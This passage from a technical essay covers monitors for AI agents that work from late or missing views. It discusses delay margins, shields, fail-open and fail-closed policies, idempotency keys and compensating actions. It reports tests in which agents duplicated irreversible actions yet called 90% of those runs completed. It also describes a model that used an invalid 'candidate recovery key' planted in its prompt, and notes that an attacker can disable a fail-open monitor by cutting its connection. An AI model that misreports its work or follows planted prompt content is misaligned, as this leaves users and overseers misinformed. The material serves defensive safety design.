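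For actions that can't be undone, the version token is a sensible default, with exceptions for changes known to be harmless. A storage monitor could ignore changes to a volume's description and audit counter, test the relevant condition when a service attaches or detaches, and escalate any other change to a person. If the provider later adds a "legal hold" field to the volume's record, setting that field would stop a pending deletion even if nobody had updated the monitor's rules. A condition guard written before the field existed would let the deletion through.

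## What can a monitor promise when its view is late or missing?

Many systems don't offer guards, and sometimes the monitor can't reach a system. The monitor then has to decide from an old view or none. An old view can still support a guarantee if the monitor can determine the view's age and how fast the facts can change.

### A margin for delay

Suppose a vehicle is approaching at 20 metres per second, and a car's sensors report its position 0.5 seconds late. By the time the report arrives, the vehicle may be 10 metres closer, so the car needs 10 metres more distance than it would with an instant reading. If a quantity can change by at most *r* per second and the view is at most *d* seconds old, the margin must be at least

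*r* × *d*.

The delay has to run until the action takes effect, because the quantity keeps changing while the monitor decides.

The same calculation works for money. Suppose a monitor reads a team's spending from a feed that is two minutes old, the payment system caps spending at 5 credits a minute, and the limit is 100. The team may have spent up to 10 credits that the feed doesn't show yet, so the monitor has to keep the feed's total plus any new payment within 90. If the feed shows 86, the monitor can allow a payment of 4 but not 5.

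This guarantee holds only if the cap is never exceeded. If a single payment can be 50 credits, a margin of 10 is far too small. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik estimated approval lifetimes from the average recent change, which makes errors rarer, but a guarantee needs the maximum.

A margin also works only for a quantity that changes gradually. A storage volume goes from unused to in use in one step, so the monitor instead has to consider which states the volume could be in.

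### Shields

A shield is a monitor that blocks actions that could lead to an unsafe state and usually substitutes a safe action. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues built shields for simulated cars and robots whose observations arrive late (*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, 2023).

An action can be unsafe before it does any harm. In the model behind the driving tests, braking slows a car by 2 metres per second every second, so a car moving at 20 metres per second needs 100 metres to stop. It can no longer stop before a crossing that is 60 metres away.

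Designers find these points of no return by treating the situation as a game between the agent and an environment that always makes the worst possible move. They start with the unsafe states, such as collisions, and add every state from which the environment can force the game into that set whatever the agent does. They repeat this until there are no more states to add. An action is safe if it keeps the game outside the final set. The shield allows every safe action and interferes only when the agent chooses an unsafe one.

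With a delay, the shield doesn't know the current state. Let *s* be the last state it observed, *A* the actions the agent has taken since, and *F*(*s*, *A*) the set of states that could have resulted. The shield can allow an action *a* only if

*a* is safe in *s′* for every *s′* ∈ *F*(*s*, *A*).

If the last reading of a storage volume was "unused" and a service could have attached to it since, the set of possible states contains both "unused" and "in use". The shield therefore blocks deleting the volume, which is safe only if it is unused, but allows copying it, which is safe in both states.

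The actions taken since the last observation can narrow the set of possible current states. *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues, 2023) describes a small game in which the last visible state could have led to either of two current states, each requiring a different action. The controller can still tell which state it is in, because the action it took from the visible state determined which one came next. A monitor therefore needs a record of the actions it has allowed as well as its readings.

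Sometimes, even with the record, no action is safe in every possible state. A car might have to brake in one state and accelerate in another. The shield has to keep the agent out of such situations, so its designers must solve the game again with the delay included.

### What delay costs

Chen, Fränzle and others introduced these "games under delayed control". The direct way to solve one is to make the pending actions part of the state. At a simulated crossing, Cano Córdoba and colleagues tracked the positions and speeds of two cars, for a total of about 1.1 million combinations. The agent could accelerate, brake or coast, so with a delay of three steps, each combination has 3³ = 27 possible lists of pending actions.

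Chen, Fränzle and others also found a method that is usually faster. It solves the game without a delay, then with a delay of one step, then two, and so on. If the agent can't stay safe when it starts from some state with a short delay, it can't with a longer one either, so the method removes that state before trying the next delay. The amount of computation can still grow exponentially with the delay.

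The table shows two of the 2023 tests. In one, a car had to avoid pedestrians, and each step of delay was half a second. In the other, a robot collected treasure in a grid while a child chased it.

| Delay in steps | Time to compute the pedestrian shield | Treasures collected | Shield interventions in 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 seconds | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 9 seconds | 34.3 | 107.5 |
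| 2 | 34 seconds | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 119 seconds | 26.8 | 122.0 |

The shields prevented every collision in the driving tests. With longer delays they braked earlier, often for dangers that never occurred. In the grid, the robot had to stay further from the child's last known position, and a delay of three steps reduced the treasure it collected by more than a third. The pedestrian shield occasionally found no safe action because its model rounded positions and speeds, but the car never broke the safety rule.

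Fränzle and colleagues later proved that in some of these games neither side has a strategy that is certain to win. In such games, a controller that chooses partly at random may be able to guarantee only a probability of success. *Towards Responsible AI*, a 2025 thesis, extends the method to pre-shields, which restrict the agent's options before it chooses, and post-shields, which correct its choice afterwards. For systems that change continuously, *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) compensates for the delay by predicting the state.

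The delay can also come between a decision and its effect. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (Larsen and Zimmermann, 2025) describes a machine that must push a box off a conveyor belt at the right station. The box stops at two other stations first and spends 8 to 10 seconds at each of the three. Counting from its arrival at the first, it reaches the right station after 16 to 20 seconds and leaves after 24 to 30. It is certain to be there between 20 and 24 seconds, so the machine can schedule a push for 22 seconds. If each stop can instead last 6 to 10 seconds, the box may leave after 18 seconds or arrive only after 20, so no scheduled time is certain to work.

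Larsen and Zimmermann also prove that no algorithm can solve every game of this kind if the number of pending actions is unlimited. If the number is limited, an algorithm exists, but it can be extremely slow. This is a reason to limit how many approved actions an agent can have waiting.

All these methods need a model of everything the environment might do. Writing such a model is realistic for two cars at a crossing but much harder for a company's databases, which colleagues and other programs can change in many ways.

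### What silence means

Suppose a storage service reports every attachment, and its reports take at most 130 seconds to arrive. If the monitor has received no report by 10:04:00, it can conclude that nothing attached before 10:01:50, but it can't tell whether anything has attached since. If reports can get lost, the monitor can't rule out earlier attachments either.

*Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) applies this reasoning to monitors that output "yes", "no" or "inconclusive". With more precise information about the delay, a monitor can output "yes" or "no" more often. A monitor that has to allow or block an action also needs a rule for the inconclusive cases.

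### When the monitor is cut off

If a monitor loses its connection to the authoritative state, its view keeps getting older and no fixed margin is enough. The CAP theorem (for consistency, availability and partition tolerance), which Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002, limits what the monitor can still do. During a partition, which is a break in the network that stops messages between machines, no system can guarantee both consistency and availability. Consistency here means that reads are linearizable, so they always reflect the latest completed change. Availability means that every request to a working machine gets an answer.

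Suppose the monitor loses its connection at 10:00 and an agent asks to delete a volume at 10:05. The owner may have withdrawn permission at 10:02, or nothing may have changed. The monitor can't tell these cases apart, so it has to respond the same way in both. Allowing the deletion is wrong if the owner withdrew permission, and refusing it is wrong if nothing changed. The monitor could wait for the connection to return, but the deletion is blocked until then.

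| Policy | What the monitor does while cut off | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Failing closed | Blocks every action that depends on the missing facts | Permitted and urgent work stops |
| Failing open | Allows actions on the last known facts | It allows actions that have since become unsafe or forbidden |
| Pre-granted allowance | Allows actions up to an amount set aside in advance | Work stops when the allowance runs out, and others can't use what is left |

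Failing open lets an attacker disable the monitor simply by breaking its connection. Failing closed lets the same attacker stop the agent's work, which is usually less harmful than letting the agent delete data. But blocking an agent from replacing a stolen password or closing a former employee's account leaves the danger in place. An operator can choose a policy for each type of action in advance, with failing closed as the default for deletions and payments.

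For some rules, an allowance avoids the choice. Suppose a team has 100 credits, and the central ledger allots 20 of them to one monitor. The ledger counts those 20 as spent, so everyone else can spend at most 80. If the connection breaks, the monitor can keep approving payments totaling up to 20 credits, and the team can't exceed 100 even though nobody knows the current total. Unlike the budget reservations described earlier, an allowance is set aside before anyone requests a payment.

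*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) passes spending rights between agents in a similar way. If a payment's outcome is uncertain, the system keeps it charged against the budget, even after a crash and restart. This may leave money unused, but it prevents an overspend if the payment turns out to have gone through.

Allowances work for budgets and quotas, but a monitor can't divide a fact such as "this volume is unused" into portions. If the monitor permitted a single deletion in advance, that permission would be a lease, which the agent could still use after the volume's owner decided to keep the volume.

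### After a timeout

The view can also go missing after the action. If an agent sends a payment request and gets no reply, the request may have failed, may have succeeded without the reply getting through, or may still be on its way. Repeating the request could pay the bill twice, and giving up could leave it unpaid.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine language models in 25,930 runs with simulated services for billing, email and other tasks. The instructions required every action to happen exactly once. The table shows how often the six strongest models caused a duplicate action.

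| What happened to the request | Could an immediate check reveal it? | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the reply got lost | Yes | 0.5% |
| It succeeded, but the server reported an error | Yes | 8% |
| It was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later | No | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice and reported success | No | 74% |

The strong models nearly always checked for the earlier action before retrying. This worked when the action was already visible, but the check found nothing when the request was still on its way. Across all models, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of runs with a duplicate, so its user would have had no reason to look for one.

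Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose a service has no protection against repeated requests, and an agent's method always finishes the task within time *T* if the first request failed. To finish, the agent must send the request again. Now suppose the first request is slow instead, and takes effect after more than *T* + λ, where λ is how long changes take to become visible. The agent observes the same things as if the request had failed, so it sends the request again, and both requests take effect.

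If no request can stay in transit longer than Δ, the agent can send a request, wait Δ + λ, and then check. In Li's test with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that assumed a limit of 120 seconds got the correct result in 99% of runs, but only 43% when it assumed 60 seconds. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even software that assumed a limit of one hour got the correct result in only 84% of runs, and the average task took 50 simulated minutes.

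Models can cause more duplicates when they are able to check. For actions that a service would repeat if asked twice, the strong models caused duplicates in 28% of cases when they could check current data and 31% when the data lagged. When they had no way to check, the rate was 13%, because they usually asked a human operator. In another test, protective software told GPT-6 Sol that the software would check before any identical retry. The model then asked the operator less often, and its duplicate rate after slow requests rose from 50% to 71%. The software's check couldn't detect a request in transit either, so a monitor shouldn't announce a check that it can't make reliably.

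### Making a retry harmless

An idempotency key is a tag that stops a repeated request from acting twice. The service stores the key with the result of the first request and returns that result for any later request with the same key. The agent can then retry without knowing what happened to the first attempt.

Li repeated the experiment with services that accepted a key for every action. The duplicate rate across the tested faults fell from 28% to 4%. When agents retried slow requests with the original key, none of the 432 retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates after slow requests came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or made up a new key for the retry.

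Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, state when a retry is justified. Let *W* be the set of situations that fit the evidence. A retry is justified if

the original key protects it, or the first attempt has ended without effect in every *w* ∈ *W*.

Like a shield's test, the second condition has to hold in every possible situation, so a reply of "not found" from a lagging copy doesn't satisfy it. The key's protection is also limited. In Liu and colleagues' test, the service promised to remember keys for 24 hours, and a retry after that would need other evidence.

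Their results also show why software, rather than the model, should attach the key. GPT-5.6 Luna, running without extra reasoning, reused the correct key in all 40 cases when the prompt mentioned no other key. When the prompt also contained an invalid key described as a "candidate recovery key", the model reused the correct one in only 10 of 40 cases. When the same invalid key was labeled "alternative key string", it reused the correct one in 39 of 40. Two other GPT-5.6 models were right every time.

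A key helps only if the service supports it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models on 12 workflows in which an action succeeded but its confirmation was lost. Simple retrying caused duplicates in 53% of runs, and adding keys reduced this only to 45%. The three services that recognised keys had no duplicates, and three others were safe because repeating the action changed nothing or the database refused it. All the duplicates came from the other six. Keys for individual calls also did not help when a workflow stopped partway through several changes.

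Checking is still useful for services without keys, if the check is thorough. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) proposes a wrapper that checks whether an action took effect. The result can be "true", "false" or "unknown", and the wrapper retries only after "false". It checks the whole result because an invoice record can exist but have the wrong amount. However, in the published algorithm, the wrapper reports failure if the answer is still "unknown" after its last attempt. An agent relying on that report could repeat an action that has succeeded, so the wrapper should report the outcome as unknown.

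### Staging and compensation

Staging means preparing an action but holding back its outside effects until every check has passed. For example, an agent can draft an email and leave it in a queue. *Cordon* (2026) stages agents' outside effects and releases them with idempotency keys. Once an effect has left the system, *Cordon* can only record it or try to compensate for it.

A compensating action, such as a refund, is a new action meant to offset an earlier one. *Atomix* (2026) describes a travel booking with a refundable flight hold, a hotel reservation with a cancellation fee and a confirmation email that nobody can take back. If the flight fails, the agent can cancel the hotel, but if it has already sent the email, the traveller has a confirmation for a trip that won't happen. It therefore makes sense to send the email last.

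Some tasks don't allow staging. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) points out that an agent negotiating on someone's behalf can't learn the other side's reaction without sending an offer. The paper also describes how compensation goes wrong when the outcome is unknown. If a payment times out and the agent immediately requests a refund, the company may refund a payment it never received. The refund service should first check that the payment happened.

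Restoring an old state can erase changes made since it was saved. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested what happens when an agent edits a file, a colleague edits it afterwards, and someone then restores the version from before the agent's edit. The file returned to exactly its original state, but the colleague's work was lost. Undo therefore needs its own check, such as restoring the file only if nobody has changed it since the agent's edit. Merging the versions worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but the merge program left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

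### Harms that compensation can't repair

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have a complete record of the earlier state, the agent must already have the authority and means to write it back, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the changed state. Data without a backup fails the first condition, and a leaked document fails the third, because deleting it from a website doesn't erase readers' memories of it or their copies.

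Other people's reactions can also outlast the correction. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, a supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws. Withdrawing the offer doesn't undo what the supplier has done. Money can also be hard to recover. If an agent with a €1,500 budget books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time, it can cancel the hotel but can't recover the cost of a non-refundable flight.

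Even a full refund doesn't undo what happened in the meantime. A customer who was charged twice may have missed a rent payment before the money came back. Li therefore counts a duplicate charge as a failure even if the agent refunds it.

Agents can't be relied on to treat irreversible actions more carefully. In Li's tests, after an unclear failure, agents repeated irreversible actions such as sending emails without checking in 9.6% of cases, compared with 6.3% for reversible ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The monitor therefore needs its own list of which actions can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi drafted one with AI help, covering 536 tools, and put 115 of them in the most severe of five classes. Any tool not on the list also defaults to that class. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, only 75 of the 148 resulting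 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe.
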